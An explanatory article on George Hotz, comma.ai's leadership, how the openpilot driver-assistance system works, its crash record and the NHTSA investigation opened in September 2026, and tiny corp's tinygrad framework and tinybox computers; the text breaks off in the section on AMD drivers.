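# George Hotz and the leadership of comma.ai, maker of openpilot

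## Who is George Hotz, and who has led comma.ai since he founded it?

George Hotz, born in New Jersey in 1989, is an American programmer and entrepreneur who goes by "geohot" online. He founded comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system for ordinary cars, in September 2015, and the machine-learning company tiny corp in November 2022. He has also publicly argued against AI doom, the view that AI more capable than humans is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. He first became known for hacking locked devices. In August 2007, aged 17, he became the first person known to have removed the iPhone's SIM lock, which tied the phone to one carrier. In January 2010 he announced that he had broken into the memory of Sony's PlayStation 3, and a year later he posted the console's private key, the secret number Sony used to mark software as genuine. Sony sued nine days later. They settled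 in April 2011 on the condition that Hotz never hack a Sony product again. In July 2014 he joined Project Zero, the Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, and he spent the first half of 2015 at the AI startup Vicarious.

### A kit for cars people already own

comma.ai's software, openpilot, provides Level 2 driver assistance. The levels come from SAE International, an engineering society whose scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both together but leaves the human driver responsible at all times, so the driver has to keep watching the road and correct the system when it errs. Only from Level 3 upwards may the driver stop watching, and then only under set conditions. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are Level 2 systems too, and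 comma.ai likens openpilot to both.

comma.ai sells an aftermarket kit that owners add to their cars, whereas Tesla and General Motors build their systems into the cars they make. The Chinese trade outlet 汽车商业评论, in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), describes the current version as a $999 device that mounts on the windscreen and holds both the cameras and the computer. A wiring harness connects it to the car's internal control network, from which openpilot reads the car's speed and the state of its steering and cruise control. The kit adds no motors or brakes, so openpilot acts on the car through the carmaker's own controllers. A supported car therefore needs electric power steering and usually adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. On some models openpilot only steers, and the factory cruise control handles following and braking.

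This arrangement splits responsibility between a carmaker, a software company and a driver, and it has twice brought comma.ai to the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The first time nearly ended the company before it had sold anything. The second was in September 2026, when the agency opened an investigation, as Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

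### The Tesla talks, the Acura and the comma one

Hotz traces comma.ai to a deal with Elon Musk that fell through. According to TubeGraph, a site that summarises a Jim Rutt Show interview with him, he was to write software for Tesla to replace a chip from Mobileye, which supplied the part of Autopilot that recognised lane lines and other cars. Tesla disputed the press account of these talks at the time, and neither side has published a contract, so Hotz's word is the main evidence for how close they came to an agreement. He then set out to build a rival to Autopilot himself.

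Hotz began turning an Acura ILX sedan into a self-driving car in October 2015, working alone, and by December he had shown it to a Bloomberg reporter. The Verge's *George Hotz, iPhone jailbreaking pioneer, is making a self-driving car* (2015) relayed Bloomberg's profile with some amazement, reporting that the car seemed to work, "sort of", and that Hotz aimed to beat Mobileye. The Robot Report, a robotics news site, put the deep-learning code at about 2,000 lines. Hotz had driven the prototype on Interstate 280, a public highway, and in January 2016 the California Department of Motor Vehicles sent him a cease-and-desist letter. Fortune (2016) reported his response that the state's rules for self-driving cars did not cover his product, because it was not fully self-driving and needed the driver's constant attention. comma.ai has relied on the same distinction ever since.

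The publicity brought in money and a team of engineers. In September 2016 Hotz presented the comma one at TechCrunch Disrupt, a startup conference in San Francisco. It was to cost $999 plus $24 a month and work on selected Honda and Acura models.

NHTSA wrote to Hotz on 27 October 2016, asking how the device complied with federal vehicle safety standards. The next day, while in China, he cancelled the device in a series of tweets from the company's account. He complained that the agency had made "no attempt at a dialog" and wrote that he would rather build technology than deal with "regulators and lawyers". He said comma.ai would look at other products and markets.

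His critics thought this a wild overreaction. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *This Is the Latest Example of Silicon Valley’s Disdain for Regulations*, pointed out that NHTSA had only asked about the product's safety, and saw the episode as typical of an industry that dislikes following rules. The Robot Report blamed his ego and short temper. The timing helps explain the regulator's interest, since a driver had died in May 2016 in a Tesla running on Autopilot, and NHTSA had just issued its first guidelines for automated vehicles.

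The critics are right that nobody banned the comma one. Brown writes in Digital Trends that the agency did not shut comma.ai down, but that Hotz could have faced fines of $21,000 a day if the company did not comply. Over a year, that comes to about $7.7 million, nearly as much as comma.ai ever raised from venture capital. But the company could have avoided the fines by answering the agency's questions. Hotz chose instead to cancel a product whose safety he would have had to document.

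Hotz may never have meant to give up much. A day after the cancellation, he called a writer for The Drive, a car magazine, who asked whether NHTSA's letter had really intimidated him. Hotz replied, "stealth mode", and the writer concluded that he was not backing down.

Barely a month later, on 30 November 2016, comma.ai released openpilot as open-source software, which anyone may copy, use and modify. Korosec (2016) covered the release in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*. The company posted all the code on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with plans for the Neo, a device to run it on. This probably also eased the regulatory problem, because comma.ai was giving away code and plans rather than selling a device, and whoever built the device was responsible for making it work safely.

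comma.ai did go back to selling hardware, and for years it kept the hardware and the driving software formally apart. Its next device, the EON, went on sale about a year later as a dashcam that could optionally connect to the car; developers could also install openpilot on it. As late as 2022 the company still called its main product a "devkit", a tool for developers. Hotz himself had never stopped driving on public roads. A reporter for Fortune (2017) rode with him near San Francisco in an Acura doing 55 miles an hour with the driver's hands off the wheel and a smartphone in a box under the mirror.

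### Who has run the company

comma.ai has had two chief executives, and neither has held the post since 2019.

| Period | Chief executive | Hotz's position | Day-to-day leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to autumn 2018 | George Hotz | CEO | Hotz |
| Autumn 2018 to 2019 | Riccardo Biasini | Head of research | Biasini |
| 2019 to October 2022 | None | President and sole board member | Increasingly Alex Matzner and Harald Schäfer |
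| October 2022 to November 2025 | None | President, mostly absent from daily work | Matzner and Schäfer |
| Since November 2025 | None known | Founder; current title unclear | Matzner and Schäfer, as far as is known |

Biasini announced his appointment on the company's blog. The post is undated, but he wrote it "almost two years" after the launch of openpilot, which suggests autumn 2018. His background was more conventional than Hotz's. He was an automotive engineer from the University of Pisa who had led work on Tesla's adaptive cruise control between 2011 and 2016. He then joined comma.ai, where he wrote the steering and speed controls for its first car and became vice-president of quality. Hotz moved to research, where he was to develop the machine-learning models that make openpilot's driving decisions and track the driver's attention.

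Biasini also set out a strategy to make openpilot the Android of driver assistance, which meant finding partners among carmakers and their large suppliers. He argued that driverless cars were a long way off and that most of the industry had overcommitted to them. New cars, he said, already had the motors to steer, accelerate and brake by themselves and lacked only good software and a computer to run it. Cars last about 15 years, and carmakers often settle on the software years before a model goes on sale, so he thought owners should be able to replace the driver-assistance computer. He counted about 5 million cars in the US that openpilot could already drive.

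Hotz stepped down as head of comma.ai in 2019, kept working on openpilot, and left in February 2020. Nobody has publicly explained the change, and the company did not appoint a successor.

TechCrunch's *George Hotz, aka ‘geohot,’ is leaving Comma.ai for a lofty AI project*, from autumn 2022, gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on an interview with Hotz and correspondence with Matzner. Hotz said that in 2018 he went to his board, of which he was the only member, and fired himself as CEO. By 2022, Matzner, the chief operating officer, and Schäfer, the chief technology officer, had long been handling the daily work. Matzner called Hotz an observer who occasionally solved a hard problem. So when Hotz announced in October 2022 that he was taking "some time away", he was confirming an existing arrangement. He stayed on as president and sole board member.

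Hotz gave his reasons in a letter on GitHub, which Tesla North's *Comma AI’s George Hotz ‘Taking Time Away’ from the Self-Driving Company* (2022) quotes. He thought comma.ai could become a consumer electronics company with more than $100 million in revenue without raising more money, but added, "I don't think I'm capable of running a company like that." He had heard that companies of different sizes need different people, and he hoped comma.ai now had people who enjoyed doing the work and not just solving the problem. He had tried to step back twice before, when the company could not yet sustain itself, and he said the second attempt failed perhaps because of "a misalignment of goals".

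Hotz told TechCrunch more bluntly that he was good "when it's wartime" and did not want to manage a supply chain that could produce 100,000 devices a year. That number was comma.ai's sales target for its comma three, which then started at $1,999. He was leaving to build tiny corp, which he still called a hobby at the time. Some readers of the letter guessed that a carmaker was buying comma.ai, but no such sale followed.

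Before that work was fully under way, he joined Twitter as an intern in November 2022, under its new owner, Musk, to fix the search feature and remove a login prompt, and he resigned within five weeks (The Verge, 2022). The Verge called him the CEO of comma.ai that year, which conflicts with TechCrunch's statement that the company had not had one since 2019. TechCrunch is almost certainly right, because it named the last CEO and the year he gave up the post, and Biasini had already called Hotz the "former CEO" in 2018. Tesla North, covering the same letter, also called Hotz president. Hotz owns most of the company and does most of its public speaking, which may explain the mistake.

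Hotz was never completely absent from comma.ai. In January 2025 he tried version 13 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, praised it, and wrote on X that comma.ai should reach the same level in two years. He wrote, "We are massively scaling up training compute", meaning the processing power used to train its models, and invited readers to work there. Wccftech, a hardware news site, identified him as the company's president when it reported his comments.

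### What changed in November 2025

Hotz probably gave up the presidency, though the evidence is thin. In January 2026, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News wrote that Hotz had left the board in November. When another replied that he was still president and majority owner, the first pointed to Hotz's LinkedIn profile, which showed his time as president ending that month, and added that there seemed to be no other news about it. People normally write their own LinkedIn entries, so the profile is some evidence that he stopped being president, but the claim that he also left the board rests only on the comment.

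Neither Hotz nor comma.ai appears to have announced his departure. He gave a talk called "Outwit, Outplay, Outlast" at COMMA CON 2025, the company's own conference, where it launched its current device, the $999 comma four. *Comma AI's Survival and Future*, a machine-generated summary of the talk, identifies him as president and self-described "Chief Cheerleader". It says he discussed rivals that had failed over the previous ten years and a future in robotics, and it doesn't mention him leaving. The summary may be incomplete, but it would be unlikely to omit a founder's resignation. Most likely, he changed his title quietly and did not break with the company.

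Later evidence is consistent with that. In December 2025, comma.ai and tiny corp held a joint event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The programme on comma.ai's site, *comma.ai/tinycorp NeurIPS event*, covered both companies' work. When NHTSA opened its investigation in September 2026, TechCrunch again wrote that Hotz had withdrawn from daily operations in 2022 and did not mention 2025. Neither he nor comma.ai had answered TechCrunch's request for comment, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story.

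Schäfer is the best documented of the people running the company in 2026. The podcast Practical AI introduced him as chief technology officer in its April episode *Open Source Self-Driving with Comma AI* (2026). Matzner is very likely still chief operating officer, but the recent evidence is weaker. MicroVentures' *Comma.ai Stock*, a page for people who trade shares in private companies, lists him in that post, but it also still lists Hotz as president, so it may be out of date. Komo's business directory lists Adeeb Shihadeh as chief product officer in *Who are Comma.ai's decision-makers?*, which calls Hotz only "founder" and puts the staff at around 100. If comma.ai has appointed a new president, it has not said so publicly.

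### Money and control

comma.ai has raised little by the standards of its industry. Its first $8.1 million came in two rounds from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and in 2021 it quietly took another $10 million from individuals. It used the later period to move into a 20,000-square-foot building in San Diego and to hire. Lee, in *George Hotz*, an interview that seems to date from around the middle of 2021, gave its revenue as $9 million and its staff as 20.

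According to Lee's notes, Hotz also owned a majority of the company and was the only member of its board. This let him appoint or dismiss any executive, including himself, which is how he fired himself in 2018. Giving up the presidency would not by itself end his control. Shareholders elect the directors of an American company, so a majority owner can usually choose them even if he is not on the board, unless an agreement with investors limits him.

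It is not publicly known whether Hotz still owns a majority of comma.ai. The company is private and does not publish its list of shareholders, the size of his stake or the terms its investors received. TechCrunch published the last firm report of the board's membership in 2022, when Hotz was the only member.

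## How does openpilot drive a car, and how safe has it proved?

openpilot decides where a car goes using a neural network that comma.ai trained on its customers' driving. A small set of hand-written rules limits how hard it can steer, accelerate or brake. Its safety remains uncertain. openpilot came first in an independent ranking in 2020, and its users have covered hundreds of millions of miles. But NHTSA is now investigating five crashes in which cars with comma.ai devices hit slow or stopped vehicles.

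### From camera image to steering wheel

While it is engaged, openpilot repeats this cycle many times a second:

1. Two cameras film the road ahead, one with a narrow view and one with a wide view.
2. A neural network uses about two seconds of recent video to predict the path the car should follow and how fast it should go. The software that runs the network on the device is tinygrad, made by Hotz's other company.
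3. A controller turns the path into commands. Some cars accept a steering angle, while others accept a torque, meaning a twisting force on the steering. For some of the second kind, comma.ai introduced a controller in *commaai/openpilot v0.8.15* (2022) that calculates the torque from a physical model and allows for the sideways slope of the road.
4. A separate microcontroller, which comma.ai calls the panda, compares each command with fixed limits and blocks any that exceed them.
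5. The remaining commands travel over the car's internal network to the carmaker's own steering and cruise-control units, which move the car.

The rules in step 4 are simple comparisons with a threshold, so comma.ai can test them thoroughly. It puts small errors into the safety code to check that its tests catch them. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the release notes from March 2026, a new tool cut this check from 45 minutes to 30 seconds. But the tests only establish that commands stay within the limits, and a car can stay within them while holding a steady speed towards a parked lorry.

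The limit on braking matters most for the crashes described below. IT之家 reported comma.ai's statement that openpilot limits deceleration by design. For most cars the limit in the code is 3.5 metres per second squared, less than half of what a car can reach in an emergency stop on a dry road. This protects people if the software brakes for no reason, because the driver behind has more time to react. But it also means a car travelling at 70 mph needs about 140 metres to stop, compared with about 60 metres when braking at 8 metres per second squared. When something blocks the lane at short range, the driver has to brake hard.

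In some cars openpilot steers but doesn't control speed, usually because of the wiring. comma.ai's harness usually plugs in at the carmaker's camera behind the mirror, where openpilot can replace the camera's steering commands with its own. In some models the cruise-control commands come from a separate radar unit elsewhere in the car, and openpilot can't easily replace those. This split complicates crash investigations because, as 汽车商业评论 points out, a comma.ai device in a crashed car doesn't prove that the same system controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes.

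Where openpilot controls speed, the driver can choose between two modes. Chill mode works like ordinary adaptive cruise control. In Experimental mode the neural network chooses the speed, and comma.ai designed this mode to try to stop for traffic lights and stop signs. 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026) reports that drivers can use openpilot on any road at up to 90 mph, and that it can't recognise traffic lights or stop signs. The point about lights and signs is a fair description of Chill mode, but not of how Experimental mode is designed.

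### Watching the driver

openpilot doesn't require hands on the wheel. Instead, another camera films the driver, and a second neural network estimates whether they are watching the road. If they look away for too long, an icon on the screen turns orange and then an alarm sounds. Pressing the brake returns control to the driver.

comma.ai improved this system's ability to spot phones in 2026. To label its training images, it asked a vision-language model (an AI model that can answer questions about pictures) whether each driver was using a phone. comma.ai checked the method on 1,000 images that people had labelled by hand. The new labels caught more real phone use than the old ones and raised fewer false alarms, and they correctly ignored all 80 phones in a second set that showed phones mounted on the dashboard but not in use.

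The company then compared phone use on 71 devices over the 60 days before the update and the 20 days after it. Phone use fell significantly while openpilot was driving, and slightly while it was not. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the 71 devices ran test versions of the software, so their owners were probably more enthusiastic than most users.

Watching the driver's eyes also has a basic weakness, since someone can face the road and still fail to notice a stopped car. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes two such cases involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, and people died in both crashes.

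### Learning from other people's driving

Early driver-assistance systems found the lane lines and then followed rules that engineers had written. Since 2021, comma.ai has trained openpilot end to end, meaning that a network learns to turn video directly into a driving decision. The network trains on video from customers' cars and a record of what the drivers did.

Training the network to copy the human driver at each moment, the obvious way to use these recordings, works poorly on its own. If the network steers slightly too far left, the car ends up a little off-centre, where careful human drivers rarely are, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The next decision is therefore likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions, so a drive ten times as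 long could accumulate a hundred times as much error.

The remedy is to let the network make its own mistakes during training and show it how to recover. Doing that on real roads would be dangerous, so comma.ai uses simulators. Its paper *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compares two kinds. The first, a reprojective simulator, warps the images from a real recording to show what the camera would have filmed from a slightly different position. The second, a world model, is a large neural network that generates the video itself. It predicts what the cameras would show next from the last few frames and a steering or speed command.

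According to *openpilot 0.11*, the warping method had two faults. It could only simulate small changes in speed, so comma.ai couldn't easily train the network to speed up or slow down to a sensible pace, and earlier versions didn't reliably choose a reasonable speed on motorways. Warped images also contain telltale flaws, and the driving network learned to react to those instead of the road.

To train its driving network, comma.ai first trained a world model, which generates video, on 2.5 million minutes (nearly five years) of customers' footage. It then trained the much smaller driving network inside the generated video, adding random errors to the steering, accelerator and brakes.

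The world model also supplies the right answer at each step, because it receives one second of video from further along the route. It can infer which actions would bring the car to that later point, even from an off-course position. The driving network doesn't receive the future video, so it learns to predict the same actions from the past alone.

comma.ai introduced this in stages. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the world model supplied the right answers but the images still came from the warping simulator. In version 0.11 it supplied both, and comma.ai believes this made openpilot the first robot in customers' hands whose driving network learned entirely inside a learned simulation. The idea goes back to a 2016 paper that Hotz co-wrote, *Learning a Driving Simulator*.

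The results are promising, though comma.ai reports little that bears directly on safety. In simulated tests on an empty motorway, the new network settled on a suitable speed more confidently, and comma.ai noticed that it reacted better around parked cars. People running the test version also began to choose Experimental mode more often than the older speed control. This shows that they liked how it drove, but it doesn't measure how often it would crash. Errors in a world model could also make the driving less safe. For example, if the model rarely generates a stopped police car in a fast lane, the driving network gets little practice at avoiding one.

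### What outside testers found

The best-known independent test dates from 2020, when Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, ranked openpilot first, ahead of General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot. It compared openpilot, running on an earlier device called the comma two, with 17 systems built by carmakers. It judged how well each system drove, how easy it was to use, whether it kept the driver attentive, whether it made clear when it was safe to use, and how it coped with a driver who stopped responding.

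Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) examined openpilot's technology in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*. comma.ai had published its finished network but not the training process or most of the data, so they trained their own version on public recordings. They tested it on recorded drives, in a simulator and in a real car, and it performed about as well as the original. They concluded that one cheap device could provide most Level 2 functions.

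Neither test measured how often people crash while using openpilot, and comma.ai has since replaced both the device and the network. The tests are good evidence that openpilot was a capable product for its time, but they provide much less evidence about rare failures at high speed, which NHTSA is now examining.

### Five crashes and a federal investigation

NHTSA opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007 on 21 September 2026. It covers openpilot and an estimated 30,000 devices from comma.ai's last three generations: the comma three, comma 3X and comma four. The agency listed five crashes into slow or stopped vehicles in the same lane. Two of them killed three people, and four injured up to 11.

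Lambert gives the most detailed account of the agency's case. NHTSA learned of the crashes from company crash reports, a consumer complaint and its own enquiries to police. It confirmed that the comma.ai system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", though a device can be on without driving the car. Its preliminary finding was that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead, but it has not said that a defect caused any of the deaths.

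One of the fatal crashes happened in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 running FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot, hit an empty, marked police car that was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with an earlier accident. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died, according to IT之家, citing state police. Much less is known about the other fatal crash. Lambert found four of the five crash reports in NHTSA's public data, and only the Louisiana report involved a death, so the missing report probably concerns the third death.

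comma.ai had already warned that stationary vehicles in the lane could affect openpilot's performance. Other companies' systems have the same weakness, and both Tesla and Ford have faced similar investigations. A release note from FrogPilot (2025) offers a clue about the cause. Its developers reduced the longest following distance from five seconds to three because the network typically lost track of cars further ahead than that. At 70 mph, three seconds is about 94 metres. If openpilot first reacted to a stopped car at that distance and braked at its usual limit, it would still hit the car at about 40 mph. This is only a rough calculation, and newer networks may detect cars from further away, but it shows why the driver has so little time to make up for a late reaction.

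NHTSA also took an interest in comma.ai's advertising, quoting the slogan "hands free driving for the car you already have" and a claim that the software can drive for hours without intervention. But comma.ai's instructions tell drivers to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. The company can fairly reply that hands-free doesn't mean eyes-free, and Ford and General Motors sell hands-free systems too. But telling drivers that the software can go for hours without their help is a poor way to keep them ready to intervene.

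comma.ai has said little in public. Its main known response is in the crash report it filed with NHTSA about Louisiana, which said that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. The company's first blog post after the investigation opened was on 23 October, when it released openpilot 0.11.2, and its home page still carried the "hands free" slogan after that.

NHTSA's investigation of openpilot is most likely still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. If NHTSA finds enough evidence, it can move to an engineering analysis, which examines the scope and severity of a problem and can lead to a recall. None of the ten newest cases NHTSA listed at the start of December, all opened between 23 October and 19 November, was an engineering analysis of openpilot.

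### Three deaths in 415 million miles

comma.ai counts more than 30,000 cars on the road with its devices and a total of 414,608,396 miles driven. Three deaths over that distance come to about 0.7 per 100 million miles. The US average for all driving was about 1.2 in 2024 and somewhat lower in 2025, so openpilot might look safer than ordinary driving. The comparison supports no such conclusion.

There have been too few fatal crashes, by a wide margin, to compare openpilot reliably with the national average. One more crash that killed two people would raise its death rate to 1.2 per 100 million miles, equal to the 2024 average. It's better to count fatal crashes than deaths, because deaths in the same car are not independent. Two fatal crashes in 415 million miles are statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06 to 1.7 per 100 million miles. The national rate of about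 1.1 fatal crashes is well within that range.

The miles also differ, because people tend to use driver assistance on motorways, which are much safer per mile than other roads. openpilot needs a fairly modern car, while the national average includes old cars, motorcycles and drunk drivers. And since a person supervises openpilot and prevents some crashes, its record reflects how well the person and the software drive together. That is the right thing to measure for a Level 2 system, but it doesn't show how well the software drives alone.

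The death count and the mileage are both uncertain too. comma.ai labels its total "miles driven", which may include miles that people drove themselves with the device switched on and miles from older devices that the investigation doesn't cover. If openpilot was engaged for only half the distance, the death rate would double to about 1.4.

The death count may be too low. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but they can only report crashes they know about. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes how Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Unlike Ford, which builds the whole car, comma.ai supplies only a device on the windscreen, and may never hear about a crash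 if the device is destroyed or the owner runs a fork.

A useful comparison would need the miles driven with openpilot engaged, broken down by road type and software version, and a similar group of cars without it. comma.ai probably already has much of the mileage breakdown, since its devices upload driving data.

### Who is responsible for a fork?

Installing a fork takes little effort. Owners can enter a web address for custom software on the setup screen, according to the project's guide, *openpilot*.

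Because openpilot is open source, outsiders can inspect its safety code, and Chen and colleagues could test its driving network directly, which nobody outside Tesla can do with Autopilot. Volunteers have added support for many cars, including several in version 0.11. Owners can keep improving a car after its maker stops updating it.

Forks can also try out ideas before comma.ai does, though sometimes with less care. openpilot used to switch itself off whenever the driver pressed the accelerator. Many forks changed this by disabling two lines of code. comma.ai made the same change in 2022. Drivers would have noticed little difference from the forks' version unless something went wrong, but comma.ai had also rewritten the safety code to block speed commands while the driver's foot was on the pedal, and adjusted the planning software so that control returned smoothly afterwards.

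Some forks also raise limits. In September 2025, FrogPilot raised one steering limit for certain Subarus from 1,000 to 1,600. The higher limit may be safe on those cars, but a buyer can't easily find out who checked it or how.

The strongest objection is that the owner isn't the only person at risk. The passengers who died in Louisiana hadn't chosen the software, and neither had the officers whose car was hit while they attended another accident. Modifying a car's brakes creates a similar danger, but a fork can spread the same mistake to thousands of cars overnight.

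However, nobody has shown that the FrogPilot fork's changes contributed to the fatal Louisiana crash, and comma.ai's own version also has trouble with stopped vehicles. NHTSA said that forks may have been involved in some of the five crashes, so others may have involved the official software. If the official version would also have hit the police car, the use of a fork does little to explain the deaths. Replaying the recorded video through both versions, if the recording survived, would help to show whether it would have.

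comma.ai strongly discourages forks with missing or weakened safety code, but its devices will still install them. It could instead make the panda accept only safety code that the company had approved, and leave people free to change everything else. That would preserve most of the benefits of openness, at the price of slowing down volunteers who add new cars, because each new model needs safety rules of its own. It would also do nothing about a network that fails to notice a stopped vehicle. And if NHTSA eventually sought a recall, comma.ai could send a fix to everyone running its own software, but people using a fork would receive it only if the fork's developers chose to include it.

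## What is tiny corp, and why did Hotz start it?

tiny corp is the company Hotz founded in November 2022, a month after he stepped back from comma.ai. It writes tinygrad, the framework that runs openpilot's driving network, and sells a computer for AI work called the tinybox. Hotz wants to make compute cheap and to break Nvidia's hold on the market for AI chips. After four years tinygrad is a working product, but the company is tiny and poses no visible threat to Nvidia.

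### Why Hotz took on Nvidia

Hotz began tinygrad in October 2020 to teach himself about neural networks. In May 2023, tiny corp announced that it had raised $5.1 million, and Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), explained his plans for the company in *the tiny corp raised 5M*. He estimated the computing power of a human brain at about 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second, which cost about $1 million to buy at the time. He feared that a few large organisations would control most of the world's computing power, and he has also argued that spreading it widely would make AI safer.

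Hotz's slogan was "to commoditize the petaflop". Cryptocurrency miners can choose a machine by its price and power use alone, and he wanted AI developers to be able to do the same. But most of them rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel), so a cheaper chip from another company is little use to them. Hotz thought rival chip startups had failed because they designed a chip first and never wrote good software for it. He planned to start with the software, using AMD chips already on sale, and design his own chip much later.

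Hotz's pitch to investors, *the tiny corp*, compared one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip on sale since 2020, with ten of AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming cards. Each option cost about $10,000. The AMD cards offered 1,230 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) to the A100's 312, but drew 3,550 watts to its 400. Hotz said the AMD cards were more than three times better value, even after three years of running costs. That looks optimistic, because with constant use and electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the advantage is about 2.3 times, counting only chips and power. That is still a large advantage if software can make the AMD cards work at full speed.

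### How tinygrad works

Neural networks mostly do arithmetic on tensors, which are grids of numbers. A framework turns a programmer's description of that arithmetic into kernels, the small programs that run on the chip. PyTorch, the most popular framework, normally carries out each operation as soon as it reaches it. tinygrad works differently:

1. It records the operations without running them. As tinygrad's documentation explains, adding two tensors does nothing until the program asks for the result.
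2. It breaks them down into basic operations of three kinds, which the company's homepage, tiny corp's *tinygrad*, describes. Elementwise operations, such as addition, work on one position in the grid at a time. Reductions, such as a sum, turn many numbers into fewer. Movement operations, such as reshaping, rearrange the grid without copying the numbers.
3. It fuses several operations into one kernel where it can. The chip then doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic.
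4. It can search for a faster version of each kernel. It times several variants, keeps the fastest and tries further changes to those.
5. It compiles the kernels into code for the chip and runs them. Programmers can also tell tinygrad to save the kernels and replay them, so that it doesn't have to prepare them again each time.

Matrix multiplication, the main calculation in most neural networks, shows how this works. Take two 2-by-2 matrices: A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). tinygrad has no basic operation for multiplying them. It first reshapes both so that every row of A lines up with every column of B. It then multiplies the paired numbers and adds up the products:

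| Row of A | Column of B | Products | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 7 | 5, 14 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 6, 8 | 6, 16 | 22 |
| 3, 4 | 5, 7 | 15, 28 | 43 |
| 3, 4 | 6, 8 | 18, 32 | 50 |

The answer is the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Storing every product before adding them up would take too much memory for large matrices. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices produces about a billion products, which would fill roughly 4 gigabytes, while each original matrix needs only 4 megabytes. Because tinygrad has recorded the sum before it starts multiplying, it can fuse the two steps and add each product to a running total instead of storing them all.

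A small set of operations also makes it easier to support a new chip. A chip needs to handle only about 25 low-level operations to run tiny corp's *tinygrad*, according to the project's description on the Python Package Index. PyTorch's developers had cut more than 2,000 operators to about 250, which Hotz thought was still far too many. Training needs no extra work for each chip, because tinygrad works out how to adjust a network before it reaches the chip-specific code.

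But supporting a chip is easier than using it efficiently. Modern GPUs have special circuits for multiplying matrices, and tinygrad has to detect when a multiplication followed by a sum can use them. The version 0.8.0 notes in tinygrad's *Releases* report 95 teraflops for matrix multiplication on the 7900 XTX, or 77% of the card's theoretical peak. That is a good result, but the developers measured it themselves, and only for one operation.

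Other frameworks use many of the same techniques. PyTorch has an optional compiler that fuses operations, and an older project called TVM also searches for fast kernels. Tinygrad is unusual in how little code it needs to do all this.

openpilot gave tinygrad its first serious use. On the phone chip inside comma.ai's devices, it replaced software from the chip's maker, Qualcomm, and Hotz told investors that it ran twice as fast. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked that figure. comma.ai's continued use of tinygrad is better evidence that it works, although Hotz founded both companies and comma.ai was hardly a neutral customer.

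### The tinybox

tiny corp makes money by selling computers for more than they cost to build. Its early machines came in red, with AMD GPUs, and green, with Nvidia's. Wccftech's *TinyCorp TinyBox AI systems retail AMD RX 7900 XTX at 15k* covers their general release in August 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *AI accelerator tinybox pro goes up for preorder for $40,000* describes a larger model that followed. HMC Tech's *Tiny Corp Tinybox Green v2* lists the 2025 version.

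| Version | Date | GPUs | Price | Company's speed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | August 2024 | 6 AMD RX 7900 XTX | $15,000 | 738 teraflops |
| green | August 2024 | 6 Nvidia RTX 4090 | $25,000 | 991 teraflops |
| pro | 2024, preorder | 8 Nvidia RTX 4090 | $40,000 | |
| green v2 | Mid-2025 | 4 Nvidia RTX 5090 | $25,000 | |
| red v2 | April 2026 | 4 AMD 9070 XT | $12,000 | 778 teraflops |
| green v2 Blackwell | April 2026 | 4 Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | $65,000 | 3,086 teraflops |

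These speeds are theoretical peaks. The first red box's 738 teraflops, for example, is exactly six times the figure Hotz gave for one card.

Taken at face value, the figures show some progress towards a cheap petaflop. A petaflop cost about $50,000 by Hotz's estimate in 2023, $20,000 in the first red tinybox and $15,000 in the 2026 version, the red v2. But Nvidia's price also fell, to about $21,000 in the Blackwell box. AMD's advantage is therefore far smaller than the threefold gap in the investor pitch, which compared AMD with an expensive data-centre chip. The Blackwell box is even slightly cheaper per gigabyte of GPU memory, which limits the size of model that a machine can run at full speed. The red v2 has only 64 gigabytes, less than half as much as the first red box.

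According to its manual, tinygrad's *tinybox*, the tinybox ran tinygrad in MLPerf Training 4.0, a round of the industry's standard contest for training speed. tiny corp says on its homepage that the machine competed against computers costing ten times as much, but doesn't say how the results compared.

Sales have been modest. TechPowerUp reported that tiny corp told customers in early 2024 that it had the parts to build 12 machines. It had 13 in stock when general sales began that August. In December 2025, Hotz put revenue from computer sales at about $2 million a year, equivalent to selling roughly 80 machines at $25,000 each.

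### The trouble with AMD

Hotz knew from the start that AMD's software was bad. In 2023 he wrote that a machine with two AMD GPUs crashed about half the time when he ran a program on it. The fault was in the driver, the software a computer uses to control its GPU, and he planned to write a replacement.

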